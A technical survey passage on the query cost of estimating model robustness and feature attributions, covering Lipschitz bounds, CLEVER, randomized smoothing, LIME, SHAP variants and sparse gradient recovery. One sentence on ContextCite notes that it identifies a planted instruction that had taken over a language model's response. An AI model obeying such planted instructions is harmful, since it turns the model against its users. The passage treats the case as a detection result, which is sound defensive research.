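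The theorem is about the largest slope in the sample, but Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend an estimate that takes a further step. They fit a smooth density to all the sampled slopes and use the point where it fades out. In tests on five functions, with 100 or 500 data points, this estimate was always slightly above the true constant. For |cos(πx)|, whose constant is 3.14, the estimate from 100 points averaged 3.36 at one setting. All five functions had a single feature, so the tests provide little evidence about models with many features.

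These are worst-case results, and Malherbe and Vayatis remark that the functions that produce such limits are nearly constant except for a spike and are of little practical interest. Their method does well on functions that are steep in many places. It rounds L̂ up to the next value on a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8. If L is 6, a single pair with a slope above 4 gives an estimate of 8, which is a valid upper limit. If 5% of random pairs are that steep, 90 queries find one with at least 90% probability. But the prober doesn't know the share of steep pairs in advance, and for a model with a narrow spike it could be one in a billion.

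Keslin gives only a lower bound, but one that is reliable under noise. For each candidate constant λ, the method checks whether any function with that constant or a smaller one fits the averaged outputs within their random error. The smallest λ that passes is the bound. Suppose the average scores are 0.40 at $30,000 and 0.70 at $40,000, and each could plausibly be off by 0.01. A slope of 0.028 per thousand dollars could explain them, so the prober can say only that L is at least 0.028. Keslin proves that the test eventually rejects every λ below the true constant as the number of queried inputs grows, but this doesn't tell a prober with a fixed budget how close her bound is to the true constant.

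### CLEVER, and a step it could not see

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) revived extreme value theory as a way to score robustness. Researchers had been measuring robustness with *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to change a model's decision. An attack that succeeds at a distance of 0.1 proves that the smallest harmful change is no larger than 0.1, but a better attack might succeed at 0.01. Weng and Zhang's team wanted a distance within which no attack can work.

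A known Lipschitz constant gives one. If the applicant's score is 0.80, the threshold is 0.50 and L is 6 in the rescaled units, the score can't reach the threshold within a distance of 0.30/6 = 0.05. For income alone, that is $10,000. In general, the safe distance is

min(margin / L, R),

where R is the radius of the region for which L is valid. With more than two classes, the margin is the gap between the scores of the predicted class and a rival class, L is the constant of that gap, and the smallest result over all rivals counts.

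Weng and colleagues' method, *CLEVER* (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), computes gradients at random points within R of the input, records the length of the longest gradient in each batch, and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. The upper limit of the fitted distribution replaces L in the formula. How gradient length is measured depends on how distance between inputs is measured. It is the ordinary length if distance is straight-line, and the sum of the absolute slopes if distance is the largest change in any feature.

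The method worked on large image classifiers, including ResNet and Inception-v3, at a time when exact verification was practical only for very small networks. The scores agreed broadly with the distances at which strong attacks succeeded, and networks with two known defenses scored higher. But the method needs gradients, and an outsider would need d + 1 queries for each one.

Later in 2018, Ian Goodfellow objected that CLEVER only estimates a lower bound, and that the estimate can be too high. His counterexample used *gradient masking*, where a model's gradients are uninformative at almost every input even though its decisions are easy to change. A steep but narrow step in the model's output is enough to cause this.

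Suppose an applicant earns $50,000 and has a score of 0.80. The score stays at 0.80 down to $49,990, drops to 0.20 over the next cent, and stays at 0.20 below that. CLEVER samples 10,000 gradients at random incomes within $5,000 of hers. The chance that any of them lands on the step is about 1%. If none does, every gradient is zero, the estimate of L is zero, and the safe distance is limited only by R. The version in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, also applies this limit, so it would return a safe distance of $5,000, although the true distance is $10.

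In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) addressed masking in networks that first pass their input through a step function, for example by rounding pixel values. They kept the step in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and demonstrated this on a 121-layer network. The method works when the evaluator knows where the step is, but training could also produce a steep step somewhere in the weights.

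*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still covers CLEVER among the methods for estimating local constants. Newer methods sample differently. *Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025), for example, spreads its samples unevenly and uses a generalized gradient that is also defined at kinks. Better sampling is less likely to miss a step, but the largest slope in a sample is only a lower bound on L.

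### Upper bounds from the weights, and the case of transformers

White-box access does give an upper bound. A neural network applies its layers one after another, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is at least as large as the constant of the whole network. This product is often far too large to be useful. Fifty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about 10¹⁵, even if the whole network barely responds to its input. Huang notes that computing a tight bound is NP-hard even for simple networks. This hardness is a limit on computing time, while the query bounds above would hold even with unlimited computing power.

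The transformers behind large language models add a difficulty. In *self-attention*, each token's new value is a weighted average of the values of all the tokens, with weights that depend exponentially on products of those values. Take two tokens whose values are single numbers x and y. In the simplest version, the first token's new value is

(x·e^(x²) + y·e^(xy)) / (e^(x²) + e^(xy)).

At x = 0, its slope with respect to x is 1/2 + y²/4. That is 25.5 when y is 10 and 2,500.5 when y is 100, so no single constant bounds the slope for all inputs. Hyunjik Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that standard self-attention has no such constant. In any bounded neighborhood the constant is finite, but it depends on the other tokens in the text.

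Known upper bounds on L for whole transformers are still very loose. In 2025, Laker Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with an enforced bound on L. To match the accuracy of an ordinary small language model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The true value of L near a typical input may be vastly smaller, but a bound that large cannot rule out any change in the output.

### Averaging the slopes instead of taking the largest

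If the prober can tolerate rare exceptions, she can replace the Lipschitz constant L, the largest local slope, with the average local slope over the distribution of inputs. Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2020) use this average in *Functions with average smoothness*, where the local slope at an input is the largest ratio of output change to distance between that input and any other.

Suppose incomes are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, and the score rises from 0.40 to 0.70 over a single dollar in the middle. The Lipschitz constant is 300 per thousand dollars, but the local slope falls quickly with distance from the rise and averages only about 0.07 per thousand dollars.

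The ordinary average of the local slope is infinite for a true jump, so Ashlagi and colleagues also use a "weak mean". This is the largest value, over all levels t, of t times the share of inputs whose local slope is at least t. For a jump of 0.30 in the middle of an interval of length 1, the local slope at distance r from the jump is 0.30/r. The share of inputs with a local slope of at least t is then 0.60/t for t of 0.60 or more, so the weak mean is 0.60.

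Learning a function to a fixed accuracy takes on the order of L^d examples, and their results replace L in bounds of this kind with the average slope. The number of examples still grows exponentially in d, though with a much smaller base, and the guarantee covers only the average error.

### Testing whether a model is close to Lipschitz

A prober who only wants to check a claimed limit may not need the value of L. Madhav Jha and Sofya Raskhodnikova introduced tests of this kind in 2011. Such a test, called a *property tester*, must accept every function that satisfies the limit and usually reject any function that is far from it, meaning that its outputs on at least a share v of inputs would have to change to satisfy the limit. It may give either answer for functions in between.

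Suppose each of d features has two settings, and the distance between two inputs is the number of features in which they differ. The test picks a random input, switches one random feature, and checks whether the output changes by more than L. A function that satisfies this limit always passes. Deeparnab Chakrabarty and C. Seshadhri showed in 2013 that if a function is far from satisfying it, each random pair reveals a violation with probability at least about v/d.

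The argument starts with all pairs of inputs, near or distant, whose outputs differ by more than L allows. Because the function is far from the limit, resolving all these conflicts requires changing at least a share v of the outputs. There must therefore be at least v·2^d/2 conflicting pairs with no input in common. Switching one feature at a time leads from one input of such a pair to the other, and at least one step must be bad, meaning that it changes the output by more than L. Several pairs might share a bad step, but Chakrabarty and Seshadhri proved that there are still at least as many bad steps as separate pairs. There are d·2^(d−1) steps in total, so the bad share is at least v/d.

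With 30 features and v = 1%, each pair of queries has at least a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding a violation. About 13,800 queries give a 90% chance of finding one, although there are over a billion possible inputs. As with random queries for a change in the score, the test needs so few queries because it ignores rare cases, so a model that behaves erratically on one input in a thousand may well pass.

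### Adding noise so that the regularity is known

*Randomized smoothing* changes the model instead of measuring its irregularity. The smoothed model adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature many times, queries the original model on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. However irregular the original model is, the share of copies labeled "approve" cannot change faster than 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ, per unit of straight-line distance. The limit depends only on σ, so it doesn't have to be estimated.

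The prober can also work out how far the majority label is certain to hold. Suppose a share p of the noisy copies around an applicant gets "approve". In the worst case, the approvals fill everything on one side of a flat boundary. If p is 93.3%, that boundary is 1.5σ away, because 93.3% of a normal distribution lies below 1.5 standard deviations. Moving a distance r straight toward it lowers the share to

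Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The share reaches one half at the boundary, so the label is safe within a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no other arrangement of approvals with the same p loses its majority sooner.

The prober has to estimate p from a sample. If all n noisy copies return "approve", the probability of this happening was pⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.001, she can rule out every p for which pⁿ is below 0.001, which leaves p of at least 0.001^(1/n). The largest radius she can certify is therefore

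σ·Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)).

| Queries, all with the same label | Lowest plausible share p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.8σ |

The radius grows very slowly with n, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million queries. Disagreement among the copies reduces the radius quickly. If 950 of 1,000 copies return "approve", the certified radius is only about 1.4σ.

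The formula does not include the number of features. In the ten-feature loan model, the corners of the applicant's neighborhood are at a straight-line distance of 0.079 from her. With σ = 0.033, or $6,600 of income, 1,000 matching labels are enough to certify the smoothed model's decision for the whole neighborhood.

This certificate does not apply to the bank's original model, which could still refuse applicants in a small region of inputs that smoothing averages away. To benefit from the guarantee, the bank would have to make its decisions with the smoothed model, which means running the original many times for each applicant.

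With large inputs, the model must also tolerate a lot of noise. Noise of width σ in each of d features moves a copy about σ√d away from the original input. For an image with 150,528 input values, that is about 388σ, while 100,000 matching labels certify a radius of 3.8σ. For the smoothed model to be certifiably right within that radius, the original model has to label almost all copies correctly at about a hundred times that distance.

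## How many queries do LIME, SHAP and other masking methods need?

*Masking* removes whole features, whereas measuring slopes involves changing them by small amounts. For example, the prober can replace an applicant's income with the average, delete a word from a text, or gray out a *superpixel* (a patch of similar neighboring pixels) in an image.

The best-known masking method is LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. The prober draws a mask z, a list of d zeros and ones in which 1 means "keep this feature" and 0 means "drop it". She builds the matching input and queries the model. After n such queries, she fits a *surrogate*, usually the linear function g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b_d·z_d, and reports bᵢ as the attribution of feature i. LIME chooses the coefficients that minimize

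Σ π(zⱼ)·(f(zⱼ) − g(zⱼ))² + Ω(g),

where f(zⱼ) is the model's output for mask zⱼ. The weight π is larger for inputs closer to the original, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the surrogate simple.

The surrogate has d + 1 coefficients, so without the penalty the fit needs at least d + 1 queries, or eleven for the loan model. How many more it needs depends on the noise in the outputs and on whether the features' effects are additive.

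### Random masks or one feature at a time?

If the outputs are exact and the effects add up, dropping one feature at a time measures all d effects exactly in d + 1 queries, and random masks cannot do it in fewer. With noisy outputs, random masks are much better.

Suppose each output has independent noise with variance σ². A prober who drops one feature at a time has d + 1 different inputs, so with n queries she can repeat each one n/(d + 1) times. The average output for each input then has variance σ²(d + 1)/n. An effect is the difference between two such averages, so its variance is

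2σ²(d + 1)/n.

Now suppose she uses random masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2. To estimate the effect of income, she compares the average output when income is kept with the average when it is dropped. Each average covers about n/2 queries and has variance 2σ²/n, so the difference has variance

4σ²/n.

The other features vary too, but they are kept about equally often in both halves, and the regression corrects for any imbalance. The formula no longer includes the number of features because every query helps to measure every effect.

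With noise of 0.05, random masks take about 400 queries to measure each effect in the loan model with a standard error of 0.005, while dropping one feature at a time takes 2,200. With 100 features, random masks need about 500. This is slightly more than the formula gives because the regression has 101 coefficients to fit. Dropping one feature at a time needs 20,200. She could reduce this to 12,100 by repeating the unmasked input ten times as often as the others, since every difference uses it, but random masks would still need far fewer queries.

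This advantage depends on the features' effects adding up. If they don't, dropping income alone measures its effect when all the other features are present, while random masks measure its average effect when about half of them are missing. Interactions between features also scatter the outputs around the surrogate, which increases the error of the estimates just as noise would, even if every output is exact.

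### What LIME converges to

LIME's software handles tables of numbers differently, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Explaining the Explainer*. It divides each feature's range into four bins with equal shares of the training data. For each query, it picks a random bin for every feature and a random value in that bin. It sets zᵢ to 1 if the value for feature i is in the applicant's bin. Garreau and von Luxburg weight each input by exp(−distance²/(2ν²)), where the *bandwidth* ν sets how quickly the weight falls with distance from the applicant.

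They prove that if the model is linear, each coefficient approaches a fixed multiple of the feature's slope, with a random error that shrinks like 1/√n. Features the model ignores get a coefficient near zero. The multiple is the feature's weighted average inside the applicant's bin minus its weighted average outside. If the score rises by 0.004 per thousand dollars, and incomes average $50,000 inside her bin and $30,000 outside, income's coefficient approaches 0.004 × 20 = 0.08.

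But if her bin is in the middle of the range, the incomes outside it lie on both sides and might also average $50,000. The coefficient is then zero, although the slope hasn't changed. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with the function 10x₁ − 10x₂ and eight other features that had no effect. The two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 with a bandwidth of 1, but the second vanished with a bandwidth of 0.53. According to their formula, a slightly smaller bandwidth would reverse its sign. More queries don't correct a zero coefficient, because the estimate converges to zero.

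The default software computes the weights from the masks rather than from the inputs. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyze this version in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. LIME again gives linear models coefficients proportional to their slopes, but it can produce misleading artifacts for models that divide the inputs into regions, as decision trees do.

*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that when the model is smooth, LIME's coefficients resemble Integrated Gradients summed over each superpixel. An image with half its superpixels grayed out differs greatly from the original, so these coefficients, like Integrated Gradients, may be a poor guide to how the model responds to small changes in the original.

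The known guarantee for how fast LIME converges is very weak. *GLIME* (2023) proves a sufficient number of queries for d features, but it includes a factor of 2^(4d), which is about 10²⁴ for 20 features. LIME doesn't need that many in practice, but it does waste queries. Suppose a mask that drops k features gets weight e^(−k). A random mask over 20 features drops about ten, so its weight is about 0.00005, and the few masks that drop fewer features dominate the fit. 500 such queries have an effective sample size of about ten, which is fewer than the 21 coefficients LIME has to fit. GLIME instead draws masks in proportion to their weights, which here means dropping each feature with a probability of 27%, so that all queries count equally.

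Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a simpler version of LIME for continuous features. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every feature and fits an unweighted linear surrogate with no penalty. With unlimited queries, the coefficient of feature i is

cov(f(a), aᵢ)/s²,

where a is the noisy input. They prove that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over the same noisy inputs, converges to exactly the same value.

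SmoothGrad needs on the order of (G/ε)²·ln(d/δ) gradients to come within ε of this limit with failure probability δ, where G is the gradient's greatest length. The LIME version's bound, for a fixed input and s, is on the order of d·ln(d/δ)/ε² queries. The two bounds grow at about the same rate for an outside prober, because she needs d + 1 queries for each gradient, which offsets the extra factor of d in the LIME bound.

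In tests on small neural networks with 2, 11 and 15 features, the two methods agreed after about 100 perturbations, far fewer than the bounds require. Reducing s made them converge faster, although the bound for LIME grows when s is small. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this mismatch comes from their worst-case analysis.

### Estimating Shapley values from a sample of masks

SHAP uses the same kind of queries but has a fixed target. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are kept, the Shapley value of feature i is

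φᵢ = (1/d) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|).

The sum is over all sets S that leave out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d sets, which is 1,024 sets for the loan model. If the prober fills in the missing features from 100 other applicants and averages the results, each value of v takes 100 queries and the total is 102,400. The counts below assume a single baseline input, so each value of v takes one query.

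Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's KernelSHAP (2017) turns this sum into a regression like LIME's. A mask that keeps k features gets weight 1/(C(d, k)·k·(d − k)), and the coefficients must add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none. If the regression includes every mask, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, even if the linear surrogate fits poorly.

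In the four-row model discussed earlier, revealing only the first feature raises the average output by 0.25, and revealing only the second raises it by 0.5. Revealing both raises it by just 0.25, so the two coefficients must add up to 0.25. The pair closest to 0.25 and 0.5 with that sum is 0 and 0.25, which are the SHAP values calculated before.

In practice, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of masks, drawn in proportion to their weights. This favors masks that keep very few or nearly all of the features. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, call this choice heuristic. Their method, Leverage SHAP, draws masks according to their *leverage scores*, which measure how much each row of a regression can influence the fit. These scores have a simple form, so the method can pick a size k from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability, then a random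 set of k features. With 100 features, about 20% of KernelSHAP's draws are masks that keep or drop a single feature, compared with 2% for Leverage SHAP.

Musco and Witter prove that on the order of

d·log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

queries are enough, with failure probability δ, to make the squared error of the estimates at most ε·γ times the squared length of the list of Shapley values. Here γ measures how badly the best linear surrogate fits. If the effects add up, γ is zero and the estimates are exact. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirmed this for linear regression models, where KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP were wrong only by rounding errors. In Musco and Witter's experiments, larger values of γ led to larger errors for every method based on regression.

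They also compared the methods at ten queries per feature, using tree models whose Shapley values they could compute exactly. On census data, the median error was 20% of the length of the vector of Shapley values for basic KernelSHAP, 7% for the optimized version in the SHAP library, and 3% for Leverage SHAP. On data about communities, the errors were 30%, 13% and 10%, respectively.

KernelSHAP now has guarantees too. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that on the order of d·log⁴d queries are enough for KernelSHAP and d·log²d for Leverage SHAP. *Adalina* (2026) studies an unbiased variant of KernelSHAP and finds a rate of d·log d/ε² both with and without leverage scores, where ε is now the total error. Leverage SHAP may therefore improve on KernelSHAP mostly by constant and logarithmic factors.

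*Adalina* also gives explicit constants, which show how conservative such guarantees are. For the loan model, guaranteeing a total error of 0.05 with 90% confidence would take about 220,000 queries, while computing every Shapley value exactly takes 1,024. The guarantee becomes useful when there are more features. With 100, it requires about 4.4 million queries, compared with 10³⁰ for the exact calculation.

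### The best current estimators

Most good estimators use *paired sampling*, which queries each mask together with its complement, the mask that keeps exactly the features the first one drops. In Musco and Witter's tests, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about four or more. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. In the Shapley formula, a mask and its complement have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the Shapley values depend only on the difference between their outputs. Pairing removes whatever the two outputs have in common.

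Fumagalli and colleagues' estimator, *OddSHAP*, fits a surrogate only to these differences and includes a limited number of interactions between features. They compared 11 estimators at about 100 queries per feature. The table gives the mean squared error of five of them on three tasks, as a multiple of Leverage SHAP's. Permutation sampling reveals the features in random orders and averages each feature's contribution. The tree proxy fits decision trees to the outputs and returns the trees' Shapley values. Regression MSR does the same, then corrects for the trees' errors.

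| Method | Text classifier, 14 features | Cancer data, 30 features | Crime data, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 8.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Leverage SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tree proxy | 4.7 | 13 | 7.1 |
| Regression MSR | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight tasks, though Regression MSR was slightly better on two of them.

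These methods choose masks without looking at earlier outputs. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses the outputs to learn which features matter most, then queries the pair of masks that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. Over 14 tasks with 14 to 111 features, it had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 queries, although other methods did better on some tasks with 20 features or fewer. It sometimes needed about half as many queries as OddSHAP for the same accuracy.

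Choosing the masks for 8,192 queries takes up to about 15 minutes of computing time on the larger tasks. Rundel and colleagues found the method worthwhile once a query takes a tenth of a second. If a query takes a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner, even though it makes more queries.

Many of these comparisons use tree models, for which exact Shapley values are easy to compute, so the rankings may not carry over to neural networks. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computed exact values for neural networks with more features than had been feasible before. Leverage SHAP again beat KernelSHAP, but a tree-based version of Regression MSR did well on some datasets and poorly on others.

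### Why explanations change from run to run

LIME draws new masks each time, so two runs on the same applicant can rank her features differently. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, measured this with 500 queries per run on six datasets. They compared the top five features from repeated runs by dividing the number of features two lists share by the number that appear in either. LIME's scores averaged between 0.65 and 0.77. Two lists that share four of their five features score 0.67, so one of the top five often changed between runs.

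If the outputs scatter around the surrogate with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.013 for the difference between two coefficients after 500 queries. The prober therefore can't reliably rank two features whose effects differ by less than about 0.025. Halving that threshold takes four times as many queries, and if two effects are equal, no number of queries will rank them reliably.

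A fixed query budget is therefore too large for some inputs and too small for others. S-LIME, which Zhengze Zhou, Giles Hooker and Fei Wang introduced in 2021, adjusts the number of queries to the input. Each time it selects a feature for the surrogate, it tests whether that feature's lead over the next one could be due to chance, and makes more queries if it could.

BayesLIME, introduced by Dylan Slack and colleagues in the same year, gives each coefficient an interval of plausible values. It also chooses new masks where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain. Chugh and colleagues point out that this rule ignores how far a candidate is from the original input. Their method, *EAGLE*, picks the candidate with the largest value of

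π(z) · zᵀVz,

where V describes the current uncertainty about the coefficients. The second factor is large for masks that test poorly measured combinations of features, and π(z) favors masks close to the original.

EAGLE's top-five lists scored between 0.78 and 0.86 for stability, higher than LIME's on all six datasets. EAGLE needed between 310 and 390 queries to reduce the uncertainty about the coefficients as much as BayesLIME did with 500. GLIME was more stable than EAGLE on ImageNet photographs, scoring 0.92 compared with 0.83, but it scored only 0.52 on handwritten digits.

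In EAGLE, V depends on which masks the prober has already used and on their weights, but not on the model's outputs. So for a given set of candidates, she could work out the whole sequence of queries before making the first one. The same is true of BayesLIME's rule, because the outputs scale every candidate's predicted uncertainty by the same factor.

Chugh and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of queries. To bring the total error of the coefficients below η with failure probability δ, EAGLE needs on the order of

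(d + log(1/δ)) / (κη²)

queries, where κ measures how evenly the masks cover all combinations of features. They conclude that the count grows linearly with d. But they also assume that the squares of each mask's entries add up to at most 1, which means that κ can't exceed 1/d, so the bound grows at least like d². Ordinary masks of zeros and ones do not meet this assumption. If they are half-random and equally weighted, κ is about 1/4 and the growth is linear again, in agreement with the variance of 4σ²/n for each coefficient.

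The proof also assumes that the model itself is linear apart from noise, so it covers the error from making too few queries but not the error from fitting a linear function to a nonlinear model.

### The error that more queries cannot fix

Suppose two features carry the same evidence, so the model's score is 0.8 if the prober keeps at least one of them and 0.2 if she drops both. With equally weighted masks, the best linear surrogate has a constant of 0.35 and a coefficient of 0.3 for each feature. It predicts 0.95 when both are kept, 0.65 when one is, and 0.35 when neither is, so every prediction is off by 0.15. A million queries would estimate the coefficients almost perfectly but wouldn't reduce these errors.

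For Shapley values, a bad fit is less of a problem. The correct values here are also 0.3 each, and KernelSHAP converges to them although its surrogate is wrong. The misfit only makes the estimates vary more between samples, which more queries can fix. With a tree proxy, however, Fumagalli and colleagues note that if the trees cannot represent the model, their Shapley values may stay wrong even with unlimited queries. Regression MSR avoids this by estimating the Shapley values of the trees' errors and adding them to the result.

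A surrogate's coefficients can have narrow intervals even when it fits the model badly. BayLIME, a different method from BayesLIME, also reports uncertainty for each coefficient. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, show that its variance is the same for every feature and depends only on the settings and the number of queries, so its intervals are no wider when the surrogate fits badly. BayesLIME's intervals do widen when the fit is poor, but they still shrink as queries accumulate, and they close in on the coefficients of the best linear surrogate, whether or not that surrogate fits well.

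Changing the scale of the output can improve the fit. Delaunay ran KernelSHAP on log-odds instead of probabilities, using up to 512 masks, which is enough for an exact answer on texts of nine words or fewer. When probabilities were close to 0 or 1, log-odds more reliably recovered rules in which either of two cues was enough. They were worse for rules that required both cues, and made no consistent difference on natural text.

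A prober can tell the two errors apart by comparing the surrogate's coefficients between runs and checking how well it predicts the model's outputs on held-out queries. If the coefficients change between runs, she needs more queries. If they are stable but the prediction error exceeds the noise in the outputs, she needs a different surrogate. She can measure that noise by repeating identical queries. In the example with two redundant features, the prediction error would stay at 0.15 however many masks she used.

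## How much does sparse or simple structure reduce the count?

Measuring every slope of a model with 1,000 features takes 1,001 queries. If only ten slopes matter, about 50 queries can be enough, even if the prober doesn't know in advance which ten. Probing with masks can also take fewer queries if a few combinations of features account for most of the output. Both reductions depend on the assumption that only a few slopes or combinations matter, which the prober can test only in part.

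### Finding a few slopes among many

A gradient is *s-sparse* if at most s of its d slopes are nonzero. A prober who knows which ten features matter can measure their slopes with eleven queries. If she doesn't know, she can use *compressed sensing*, which recovers a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries.

Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)*, combine compressed sensing with finite differences. As in SPSA, the prober moves all the features at once by a small step h, each up or down at random. The output change divided by h is approximately

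z₁g₁ + z₂g₂ + … + z_d·g_d,

where gᵢ is the slope for feature i, and zᵢ is 1 if that feature moved up and −1 if it moved down. She repeats this with about b·s·ln(d/s) different sign patterns, where the constant b is typically near 1. For d = 1,000 and s = 10, b = 1 gives 46 patterns, or 47 queries including the one at the original input. Even b = 3 would take only 140 queries.

Forty-six equations are too few to determine 1,000 arbitrary slopes, but they can determine them when only ten are nonzero. In principle, even 20 well-chosen equations are enough, because two different gradients with ten nonzero slopes each differ in at most 20 slopes, and 20 suitable equations can distinguish every such pair. But finding the right ten features by trial would mean checking about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations, and small errors in the outputs could lead to the wrong one. Using 46 equations instead of 20 makes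 a fast search possible.

The algorithm first averages the measurements, as SPSA does, to estimate each feature's slope with an error of about 15% of the gradient's length. If the ten nonzero slopes are equal in size, each is 32% of that length, so most of them stand out, along with some false candidates. The algorithm then fits the slopes of the best candidates to the measurements, keeps the ten largest, and looks for features that explain the remainder. Averaging alone would need about 4,000 sign patterns to reduce the error in the whole gradient to 50% of its length.

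Compressed sensing theory proves that on the order of s·log(d/s) patterns are needed, while the recommendation to use b near 1 is practical advice.

Real gradients rarely contain exact zeros, so Cai and colleagues require only that the slopes shrink quickly when sorted by size. If the i-th largest slope is at most 1/i² of the gradient's length, the slopes beyond the tenth have a combined length of at most 1.8% of the total. If the slopes shrink only like 1/i, that share can reach 32%. They found that the sorted slopes fell quickly at 100 random points in a portfolio problem and an attack on an image classifier. But gradients became less sparse as the optimizer approached a minimum. A variant called AdaZORO therefore adjusts s as it runs, and uses ordinary linear interpolation if the gradient is dense.

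Choosing queries based on earlier outputs can reduce the number needed when the gradient is sparse, but not when it is dense. *Gradient Compressed Sensing* (Qiu and Tong, 2024) randomly divides the features into groups, so that most groups contain at most one large slope. Suppose a group has 100 features, and only feature 37 has a nonzero slope, of 0.004. Moving every feature in the group by one unit changes the output by 0.004. Moving feature 1 by one unit, feature 2 by two units, and so on up to feature 100 changes it by 0.148. Dividing the second change by the first gives 37, which identifies the feature.

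Small slopes elsewhere in the group would blur this ratio. Qiu and Tong therefore split the group into blocks and give all the features in a block the same number, with random signs so that the small slopes partly cancel. The ratio then identifies the block with the large slope, and they repeat the process inside it with a finer division. The total is on the order of s·log log(d/s) queries. With d/s = 100, log log(d/s) is 1.5 and log(d/s) is 4.6, so the constants matter more than this improvement. The proof also requires the large slope to be about 135 times the combined length of the others in its group, and steps so small that the outputs must be nearly exact. In tests on functions with 10,000 features, the method still did better than 12 existing ones.

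### A sparse surrogate for masked text

A linear surrogate for masks has one coefficient per feature, so the same saving is possible if most coefficients are close to zero. The usual tool is the *LASSO*, a regression that minimizes

Σ (yⱼ − b₀ − b₁zⱼ₁ − … − b_d·zⱼ_d)² + λ·(|b₁| + … + |b_d|),

where yⱼ is the output for mask j. The penalty, whose strength is λ, sets many small coefficients to exactly zero.

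*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse regression to find which sentences in a supplied text led a language model to make a statement. For each query, the method randomly keeps or removes each sentence and records the log-odds of the original statement. It then fits a linear surrogate to the results. In one example, 32 queries gave a good surrogate for a text of 98 sentences, while ordinary regression would need at least 99. If five sentences mattered, s·ln(d/s) would be about 15, roughly half the number of queries used.

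Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that usually only a few sentences are relevant, even in long texts. They call a sentence relevant if removing it changes the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat every other method they tested on three datasets and two small open models, including one that removed each sentence in turn. When a planted instruction had taken over the model's response, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to individual tokens and likewise reports that it can work with fewer queries than there are sources. These results don't guarantee that 32 queries will be enough for another text.

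### Interactions between features

A linear surrogate leaves out interactions. To include them, we can write the output as a sum with one term for every set of features. If S is the set of features that a mask keeps, the *Möbius expansion* is

f(S) = Σ a(T), summed over all sets T inside S.

The term a(T) contributes only when every feature in T is present. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small language model scoring the movie review "Her acting never fails to impress". The words "never" and "fails" each have a negative term, but their joint term is strongly positive, and all the terms add up to a score of 0.98. Masking "never" removes every term that includes it, and the score falls to −0.96.

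The *Fourier expansion* instead sets xᵢ to 1 if feature i is kept and −1 if it is dropped:

f(x) = Σ c(T) · (product of xᵢ for all i in T), summed over all sets T.

Each coefficient c(T) is the average, over all masks, of the output times that product.

For the two redundant features discussed earlier, the score is 0.8 if at least one is present and 0.2 otherwise. The Möbius terms are 0.2 for the empty set, 0.6 for each feature, and −0.6 for the pair. Dividing each term equally among its features gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The Fourier expansion is 0.65 + 0.15x₁ + 0.15x₂ − 0.15x₁x₂. A linear surrogate leaves out the last term, so its predictions were all off by 0.15.

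With d features there are 2^d terms, and in general it takes 2^d queries to find them all. But if only K terms are nonzero, far fewer queries are enough. Suppose the score rises by 0.3 when features 2 and 7 are both present, and nothing else matters. The prober starts with all the features present and drops each in turn. The rise disappears only when feature 2 or feature 7 is dropped, so about d queries identify the term.

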